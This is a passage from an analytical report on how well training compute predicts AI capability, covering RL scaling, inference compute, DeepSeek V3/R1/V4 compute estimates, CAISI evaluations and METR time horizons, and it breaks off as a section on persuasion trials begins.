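Khatri and colleagues measured these curves on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training set, so their forecasts apply to problems similar to those used in training. They saw a similar trend on the AIME 2024 competition. But in runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while scores on the held-out problems kept rising.

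Cheng and colleagues tested forecasts on a wider range of tasks. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps and used them to forecast results up to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The forecasts were accurate for mathematics and for average scores but less reliable for coding and planning. They also compared the S-curve with a simpler law in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The two were nearly identical over the first 200 steps. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler law, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off.

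According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reports the same kind of steady rise in training scores for its 2026 model Muse Spark. Scores that rise steadily may still level off, because the middle of an S-curve looks almost straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute. These forecasts also extrapolate much less than those for pre-training. Khatri and colleagues extended their curves by a factor of two to three, compared with at least a thousand for OpenAI's GPT-4 forecasts.

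The training needed also depends on the task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, generated logic puzzles and varied the number of reasoning steps each one required (its depth). The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of depth, with an exponent of 1.05 for puzzles with only "if–then" rules and 2.60 for puzzles that also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all". Doubling the depth therefore took about twice as many training steps for the simplest puzzles and six times as many for the most complex. Compute may grow faster than this, because deeper puzzles probably need longer answers, and each training step would then use more compute.

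Training on the most complex puzzles also raised the average score on eight ordinary reasoning benchmarks by up to 10.7 points, while the gains from simpler puzzles levelled off early. Additional compute improved results more when the puzzles were more complex, much as it does with richer pre-training data.

A single total for reinforcement-learning compute doesn't show how a developer used it. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divides the total into three parts: generating answers, updating the model and running any separate model that grades the answers. With simple rule-based grading, the runs with the best training rewards used about 72% of their compute for updates. With a separate grading model, the best share was about 44%, partly because grading used some of the compute.

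The evidence that this division affects ability is weaker. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the best accuracy under each of five grading methods ranged only from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 mathematics questions. The standard error is about 2 points, so those differences could be noise. The study gives good reason to publish the breakdown but doesn't establish which division is best.

### Compute spent on answering

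A model can also score higher without changes to its weights if it reasons for longer before answering. This extra computation doesn't count as training compute, so it could weaken thresholds based on training compute. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern, suggesting that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) concludes that longer reasoning weakens limits on training compute without making them useless, because models with more training compute still score higher for any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla did this work during a fellowship at MIRI, which has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23. The post doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's position.

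The cleanest comparison is between two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each run at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Both models usually scored higher with more effort. The larger model, which had about nine times as much training compute, scored higher across the whole range of token counts. It activates only about 1.4 times as many parameters per token, so using more compute per token isn't the main reason it scored higher.

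The benefit of longer reasoning varied by task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as it raised the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more per token. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models benefit more on harder tests. The estimated rates are rough because each model had three effort settings.

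Ruiloba Portilla also looked at a wider sample, grouping models by training compute and averaging the ten best scores at each level of token use. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The post describes this as a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14.

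The difference in compute per answer may be smaller than the difference in tokens, because smaller models use less compute per token. If the models with ten times the training compute had about three times as many parameters, the smaller models could use 14 times as many tokens with only four or five times as much compute per answer. That might still be expensive for a company serving millions of users, but someone who needs a few good answers could easily afford it.

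The post also finds that, in every release period, scores level off after a certain number of tokens. This is weaker evidence of a limit than it seems, because the points come from different models. A weak model that uses many tokens lowers the average at high token counts, even if a stronger model would have kept improving. The token count at which scores peak has also generally risen over time.

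A developer could also use longer reasoning to produce training data, by letting a model reason at length, keeping its best answers and training a new model of similar size to produce answers of that quality more quickly. Repeating the process might raise capability without a large pre-training run. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year, which would make such training data much cheaper to produce, but finds no direct evidence that developers are repeating this process. Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the EU AI Act does, would capture some of the compute involved, but counting only pre-training would miss all of it.

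## DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base model, a month later. Both scored close to the leading models of the time, although their training compute was well below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek also published enough detail for outsiders to check the compute calculations, which makes these models a good test case for compute thresholds.

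### V3's training compute

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold.

The reported chip-time provides a separate check on the compute estimate. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, or 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds, which implies that each chip averaged 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same 16-bit peak speed of just under 10^15 FLOP per second. Utilisation was therefore about 35%, within the usual range of 30–50%. DeepSeek did much of the calculation in an 8-bit format, for which the chip's peak is twice as high,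 so utilisation measured against that peak was about 17%.

The chip-time also rules out the total of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP that Mertens and colleagues used, because each chip would have had to run at about three times its peak 8-bit speed.

Extending V3 to longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the whole run cost $5.6 million. This figure covers GPU time for the official training run, and DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and experiments.

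### Scores against larger training runs

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 11.6 times as much compute as training V3. DeepSeek tested both base models in its own framework with the same settings, and V3 scored higher on all nine coding and mathematics tests, including MATH, a set of competition problems (61.6% to 49.0%). It also led on MMLU-Pro, by 64.4% to 52.8%. Llama was slightly ahead on the common-sense test HellaSwag and clearly ahead on RACE-High, a reading-comprehension test (56.8% to 51.3%). Llama also predicted ordinary text slightly better, at 0.542 bits per byte against 0.548. The data-quality experiments produced a similar pattern, with the smallest gains on everyday common sense.

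The next table compares the models after post-training. The R1 scores come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and DeepSeek ran all of these tests itself.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 73.3% | 72.6% | 78.0% | 75.9% | 84.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 51.1% | 49.9% | 65.0% | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 9.3% | 16.0% | 39.2% | 79.8% |
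| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 17.1% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 24.5% | 38.8% | 50.8% | 42.0% | 49.2% |

Among the three rivals, only Llama has a compute figure from its developer. Epoch AI inferred GPT-4o's compute from benchmark scores, so V3's wins over GPT-4o are weak evidence that V3 performed better with less compute.

The slope from the 809-model study gives a rough estimate of V3's advantage over Llama. With 11.6 times the compute, Llama should have been ahead by 0.84 in log-odds on MMLU-Pro, but V3 was ahead by 0.14 after correction for guessing. The total difference of 0.98 is equivalent to about 17 times as much compute, which is large but not extraordinary. Efficiency among major developers' models typically varies by a factor of about four, so roughly one random pair in seven would differ by at least 17-fold. This pair was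 also not chosen at random, since it is famous for its large gap.

DeepSeek had also fine-tuned V3 on answers from an internal version of R1. Fine-tuning the older V2.5 on similar data raised its score on a set of 500 MATH problems from 74.6% to 83.2%. Part of V3's lead in mathematics may therefore come from reasoning training that V3's compute total does not include. The comparison of base models avoids this problem.

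### What reinforcement learning added

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes two models trained from V3's base model. DeepSeek trained one of them, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers in the right format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But R1-Zero mixed languages and was hard to read, and it scored only 46.6% on the instruction-following test IFEval.

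To make R1, DeepSeek added example solutions, fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and another round of reinforcement learning with more general goals. R1 scored 83.3% on IFEval, still slightly below V3's 86.1%. The last stage mostly improved ratings of open-ended answers and did little for mathematics.

R1 scored about twice as high as V3 on AIME, but only seven points higher on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek attributes the small gain in software engineering to a shortage of training data for such tasks. Leaked questions could have inflated the AIME scores, because that competition took place before V3's data cutoff in July 2024. Leaks are less likely to explain R1's gain on the Chinese olympiad CNMO 2024, which took place after the cutoff. R1 scored 78.8% on it, compared with 43.2% for V3. R1 also reasons at greater length before answering, which accounts for some of its advantage.

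The *Nature* article gives the cost of this training in its supplement. The appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* lists 147,000 H800 GPU-hours: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1. At $2 an hour, that is $294,000. The total excludes trial runs on a smaller model and the pre-training of V3, which produced the model that this training improved.

DeepSeek gives no FLOP figure for R1. Training R1 took 5.5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training V3, but probably a smaller share of the FLOP. At the 5–20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, R1's training would have used between 2.6 × 10^22 and 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1–3% of V3's pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. That estimate looks far too high, because each chip would have had to run at nearly twice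 its 16-bit peak to do that much computation in 101,000 GPU-hours.

At the same slope, R1's gain over V3 on MMLU-Pro is equivalent to 4.6 times as much training compute. A model trained with V3's recipe would have needed about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match R1's score, enough to put it above the European threshold. R1 used about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

### Misclassification or progress over time

V3 and R1 are evidence that a compute threshold can misclassify models. A rule based only on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover Llama 3.1 405B but miss V3, which used far less compute and still did better on most of the tests they share. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute, and suggests that thresholds could identify models that deserve scrutiny, even if they don't predict exactly how capable those models are.

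Defenders of compute as a proxy can reply that V3 is roughly what a good developer should have achieved by late 2024. A comparison with DeepSeek's previous model, V2, supports them. V2 took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and its base model scored 51.4% on MMLU-Pro. If the slope from the 809-model study applies, the increase in compute from V2 to V3 accounts for about 70% of the gain in log-odds on that benchmark. V3 also came 21 months after GPT-4 and took about a sixth of its estimated compute. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, it would fall 6.8-fold over that time.

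But V3 did better than GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, scoring 59% compared with 33% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. And the difference in release dates explains little of the gap with Llama 3.1 405B, which came out only five months before V3. Even if the compute needed for a given level of performance fell tenfold each year, five months would account for a factor of only 2.6 out of the 17-fold gap.

V3 also scored far above the pooled trend on GPQA Diamond. If scores start at the chance level at 10^24 FLOP and rise by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, V3 should have scored about 31%. Denain sees R1 outscoring older models with the same compute as a sign of algorithmic progress. That may well be right, but a fall in the compute needed to reach a given score is also an argument against a fixed compute threshold.

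Another possible explanation, which some observers suspect, is that DeepSeek trained its models on outputs from GPT or Claude. If so, its recipes look more efficient than they are, as with other distilled models. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that DeepSeek's report on its later V4 models doesn't confirm this suspicion. DeepSeek says it used its own models as teachers, with R1 and V2.5 for V3's post-training and in-house specialist models for V4. It also says it filtered mass-produced machine-written pages out of V4's web data.

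R1-Zero's gain on AIME came from rewards for correct answers, not from imitating another model's reasoning, so copying can explain at most part of DeepSeek's results. Copying may still have contributed, because V3's base model could have learned from AI-written text on the web.

### The US government's tests in 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, NIST, compared R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gaps were largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

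This supports the view that DeepSeek's models were weaker on practical work than on familiar exams. GPT-5 and V3.1 both came out in August 2025, so the results don't show how the original V3 compared with the models of late 2024. They also can't show how much of the gap came from compute, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's training compute. The announcement isn't neutral in tone, since it contrasts American with "adversary" AI and quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that American AI "dominates". Some of the benchmarks were private, which protects them from leaks but prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

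### V4 and V4 Pro

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 series on 24 April 2026 and the official version of V4 Pro on 13 August, according to SemiAnalysis. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate pre-training compute for both models in the series:

- V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.
- V4 Flash has 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens, which gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than V3.

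V4 Pro's full training compute is probably above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although DeepSeek hasn't published a total. Pre-training alone comes to 97% of the threshold, so another 3 × 10^23 FLOP would take the model over it. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into a single model. The 6ND rule also omits the attention calculation, which matters more for V4 because DeepSeek trained it on texts of up to a million tokens.

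DeepSeek puts V4 Pro about three to six months behind the leading models on reasoning benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts it about eight months behind, with performance close to GPT-5's. CAISI tested the preview on nine benchmarks chosen in advance, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check its set-up, it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond result. Some of CAISI's scores are below.

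| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

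V4 Pro is within a few points of GPT-5.5 in mathematics but more than 30 points behind on the last three tests. Long tasks can't fully explain this, because the gap is only seven points on SWE-bench Verified, which is also an agent test. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were not public, so developers had less chance to prepare for them.

CAISI combined the results into one score per model, giving equal weight to five subject areas. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 12 times as high. The eight-month lag depends on which tests CAISI chose and how it weighted them. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's security score from a subset of the tasks. It capped the tokens that models could use on agent tasks, and a higher cap might have changed some scores.

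An eight-month lag is compatible with a steady decline in the compute needed for a given capability. If that compute falls three- to tenfold a year, it falls two- to fivefold in eight months. V4 Pro would then be on trend if training GPT-5 took between 2 and 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is plausible, but it can't be checked without a reliable figure for GPT-5's training compute.

V4 Pro is therefore a much weaker counterexample than V3 was. It is probably above the European threshold. Its training took only about a tenth of the 10^26 operations that California and New York use as their limit, but CAISI found it clearly behind the frontier, so it does not show that a frontier model can fall below that limit.

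V4 Flash is now the better example of a capable model below the European threshold. Its base model beat that of V3.2, a later version of V3, on 17 of 24 tests in DeepSeek's own evaluation. DeepSeek reports that, with maximum reasoning, V4 Flash performs about as well as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tasks. This claim needs an independent check because CAISI's evaluation covered only V4 Pro.

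V4 Flash still trails V4 Pro on knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks. The two base models were trained with nearly the same recipe, but V4 Pro used 3.9 times as much compute. V4 Pro scored 55.2% on a test of obscure facts, against 30.1% for V4 Flash. The gap was smaller on MATH, at 64.5% against 57.4%. Extra reasoning can make up for a smaller training run on some problems, but it can't supply facts the model never learned.

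## Agentic and long tasks

Agent tasks take many steps, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. Training compute might therefore predict success on them less well than scores on exam questions. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, but so has training compute, which makes it hard to tell how much the growth in time horizons depends on compute.

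### How METR calculates a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. The longest are programming and research projects that take eight hours or more. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and used the geometric mean time of their successful attempts as each task's length. For 21 tasks, it used researchers' estimates instead. Each model then tried every task about eight times, with automatic scoring.

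METR fits an S-curve to each model's results:

log-odds of success = slope × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, and h is the model's time horizon. The slope sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for 80% success are four to six times shorter than those for 50%. If they are five times shorter, the slope is about 0.86, and a model has a 35% chance on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon. At the same ratio, a model with a 12-hour 50% horizon would fail one in five tasks that take a person 2.4 hours.

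In the original study, the time horizon of leading models doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025.

METR cautions on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that a time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run on its own. The human times used to measure that difficulty come from people with little background in the particular project. On a set of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers, so the same model would have a much shorter horizon if measured in maintainers' time.

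### How reliable the newest values are

METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours on that set. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives the same figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. When METR added that model in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

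Estimates of shorter horizons are uncertain too. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks but 3 hours 34 minutes in METR's January table, although the model hadn't changed. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting that had raised recent estimates by up to a quarter.

The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift all horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time could also change if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler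 couldn't test.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always raise its difficulty for AI models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

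In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A model with a long time horizon on automatically scored tasks therefore isn't necessarily competent at work that depends on judgement.

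### A model linking time horizon to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to work out what would happen to time horizons if compute grew more slowly. They start from a simple equation:

Y = F(AC)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is a multiplier for better algorithms, so AC is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. A second equation describes how algorithms improve:

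growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

E is the compute a developer spends on experiments. More experiments speed up progress, while a higher A slows it down because good ideas become harder to find. λ and β set the strength of these two effects. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. If A grew more slowly than that, E^λ would outpace A^β and progress would speed up, and if A grew faster, progress would slow down.

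The horizon's growth rate then depends on the elasticity of F, written γ here, which is roughly the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute. Growth of Y is then γ × (1 + λ/β) times the growth of total research compute. In their data for OpenAI from 2018 to 2025, the time horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. So γ must have been constant while effective compute rose enormously, and only a power law has a constant elasticity:

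Y = k × (AC)^γ

Here k is a constant. If this equation is right, halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly after about 2028, according to The Information. If that happens, the model forecasts a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

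The conclusion depends on assumptions that can't be tested with two steady trends. The model treats experimental compute as the only limit on algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research without extra compute. When they added human researchers to the model, using estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that version still doesn't include AI systems doing research.

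Using a single multiplier for algorithms is also a strong assumption. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that some improvements save a larger share of compute at larger scales. If so, no single value of A applies to both small and large models.

### The test on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

If the power law holds, log horizon should rise linearly with log training compute within each model family, with the same slope in every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 by fitting one slope to 30 data points, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and benchmark. Training compute explained about 91% of the variation left after accounting for those constants (partial R² = 0.906).

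Whitfill and colleagues imputed most of the horizons in this test from benchmark scores. They ran METR's own tasks only on the Llama models, and less carefully than METR normally does. Imputation makes the test less independent than it looks. If all of a benchmark's questions take people about the same time, METR's formula just rescales the log-odds of a score to get log horizon. The imputed points therefore largely repeat a finding about ordinary benchmarks, that log-odds rise fairly steadily with log compute within a model family. The 30 points also come from far fewer than 30 models, because the same model appears under several benchmarks.

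The curve flattened at the top, which a power law doesn't predict. Whitfill and colleagues suspect that this was partly because Meta trained all three Llama 3.1 models on about the same amount of text. For the 8B model, that was far more text than optimal, meaning that a larger model trained on less text could have reached a lower loss with the same compute. They used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to estimate the least compute that could have reached each model's loss. When they substituted this estimate for the model's actual compute, the partial R² rose to 0.949.

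This adjustment helps because it makes the curve straighter. With the C4 constants, it cuts the 8B model's compute by a factor of about five, from 7.2 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but leaves the 405B model's almost unchanged. This widens the gap between the 8B and 70B models more than the gap between the 70B and 405B models.

Some flattening remained, and a curve whose elasticity falls as compute grows fitted even better, with a partial R² of 0.972. Using that curve raises the forecast delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families.

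They estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times the training compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long when algorithms stay the same. Given how fast horizons and compute grew, this implies that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. The 95% interval is wide, from about 2 to 37, but the central estimate is close to Ho and colleagues' 2.8.

### A faster trend than the model assumed

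METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The correction in March probably lengthened the 131-day figure to about 137 days.

A fall in doubling time from 196 days to 131 means growth about 1.5 times as fast. If research compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to have grown eightfold a year since 2023 to fit the model. In Whitfill and colleagues' reconstruction, the growth of OpenAI's compute looks roughly steady up to 2025, with no acceleration of that size.

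If compute growth didn't speed up, either γ rose or algorithms improved faster. Faster algorithmic progress is more plausible, because a rising γ would mean that F isn't a power law and gets steeper with scale, whereas the Llama and Qwen data show it flattening. With γ at 0.454 and training compute growing 4.1-fold a year, a 131-day doubling time implies that algorithms, including post-training, became about 17 times as efficient each year. At a fixed amount of training compute, the horizon would then grow 3.6-fold a year rather than the 1.8-fold implied by the original estimate, so a compute threshold would become outdated faster.

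The extra growth may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post on the January update, predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of compute and developers can no longer expand it so quickly. If so, the long-run link between compute and time horizons would still hold, and slower compute growth would still delay longer horizons, though from a higher starting level.

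A lasting change in how research gets done would be a bigger problem for the model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this possibility with access to company data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own benchmark index. METR was confident that faster compute growth wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that share very uncertain.

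If METR is right, compute for experiments isn't the only limit on algorithmic progress, and forecasts that tie horizons to compute growth will exaggerate the effect of a slowdown in that growth. Outsiders can't check the finding properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The finding also can't explain the faster growth in the January table, because most of that growth came before October 2025.

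Some of the speed-up may also come from the choice of scale. In METR's January table, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. Most of that rise falls in the range where Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI models. But horizons then rose about 12-fold in a year, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, and those values lie above that range.

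### Why date and compute are so hard to separate

The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compared METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's compute estimates and found that horizons grew about fivefold for each tenfold increase in compute, with an R² of 0.73. Among GPT models alone, the increase was 3.2-fold and the fit was closer, but there were only four data points. The post acknowledges that neither figure isolates the effect of compute, since newer models also had better algorithms. Qwen2 72B, for example, used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but had a much longer horizon. Compute estimates were also missing for several of the strongest models, including o1 and o3.

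Newer leading models also tend to be larger, so the effects of release date and size are hard to separate. If horizons grow 3.4-fold a year, as in Kwa and colleagues' study, and training compute grows 4.1-fold, each row below fits both trends equally well.

| Horizon gain from ten times the compute | Yearly growth due to compute | Yearly growth due to everything else |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0-fold | 3.4-fold |
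| 2.8-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 7.3-fold | 3.4-fold | 1.0-fold |

These rows can be distinguished only by using models trained with unusually much or little compute for their release date. A regression on both date and compute doesn't help much when there are few such models. If date and log compute have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error on each effect is about three times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The Llama and Qwen test is useful despite its faults because models in the same family use very different amounts of compute at about the same date.

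### Forecasting agent benchmarks without compute

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) wanted to forecast frontier models' scores on agent benchmarks, but developers no longer disclosed compute for most of those models. They instead used release date to predict a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers, then used an S-curve to predict the benchmark score from that rating.

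They first compared six methods on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, fitting each method to older models and predicting newer ones. Some methods used the first principal component of benchmark scores, Ruan and colleagues' measure of general capability, instead of Elo. The table gives the typical error for frontier models in percentage points.

| Starting point | Straight to benchmark score | Through Elo | Through first component |
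|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted better than compute in both two-step methods, though the test included few frontier models and some test periods lasted only about two months. When Pimpale and colleagues fitted curves to all 38 models, compute did better, with an error of 10.2 points. Date had an error of 14.6 points because developers release small models every year. Date works at the frontier because it reflects both growth in compute and better training methods. These tests used exam-style benchmarks, so they don't establish that the method works for agents.

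Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three benchmarks for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, they forecast 54% with a simple scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) and 87% with the best public scaffolds. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, they forecast 0.73, where 1 is the expert baseline.

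Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 79% on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's later tests, which falls between the two forecasts. That is well above the forecast for simple scaffolds, which Pimpale and colleagues had called conservative because it didn't allow for reasoning models. The higher forecast, 87%, may have been out of reach because some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI's audit, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, found this flaw in at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, so a model that solved everything correctly might score only about 84%.

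The RE-Bench forecast was probably too cautious. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks, so it should already match the average human result on more than half of eight-hour tasks. This evidence is indirect because RE-Bench supplies only a few of METR's tasks and the two use different scoring rules.

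### Scaffolds and token budgets

The same model can get very different scores depending on its scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold, which offered two command shells and a file editor and stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The best public scaffold for that model reached 62.2%. On an S-curve with the slope of 0.86 used above, that improvement equals a horizon four times as long. With Whitfill and colleagues' γ, a developer would need about 22 times the training compute for the same gain. Both conversions are rough, but a difference in scaffolds could clearly hide a tenfold difference in compute.

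Comparing models with the same scaffold can be unfair, because the scaffold may suit some models better than others. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR slightly modified its standard scaffold for o1 and o1-preview. METR now chooses a scaffold for each model after trials on a separate set of tasks, and fixes problems unrelated to the model's ability. This gives a better estimate of what each model can do, but the estimate also depends on how much effort METR puts into the set-up.

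Token limits matter most on long tasks, where a capable model may run out of tokens before it finishes. METR limits the tokens and time for each attempt and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. If a limit is too low for models that reason at length, their measured time horizons will look too short for their training compute.

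## Randomised trials of AI persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion only by its effect on people, whereas a program can check whether an agent finished its task. Randomised trials of persuasion are expensive, but they include the clearest experiment on how training compute relates to a potentially dangerous capability. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 707 political positions.

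Participants rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. It was about 10 points for leading models.

### Scale with identical post-training

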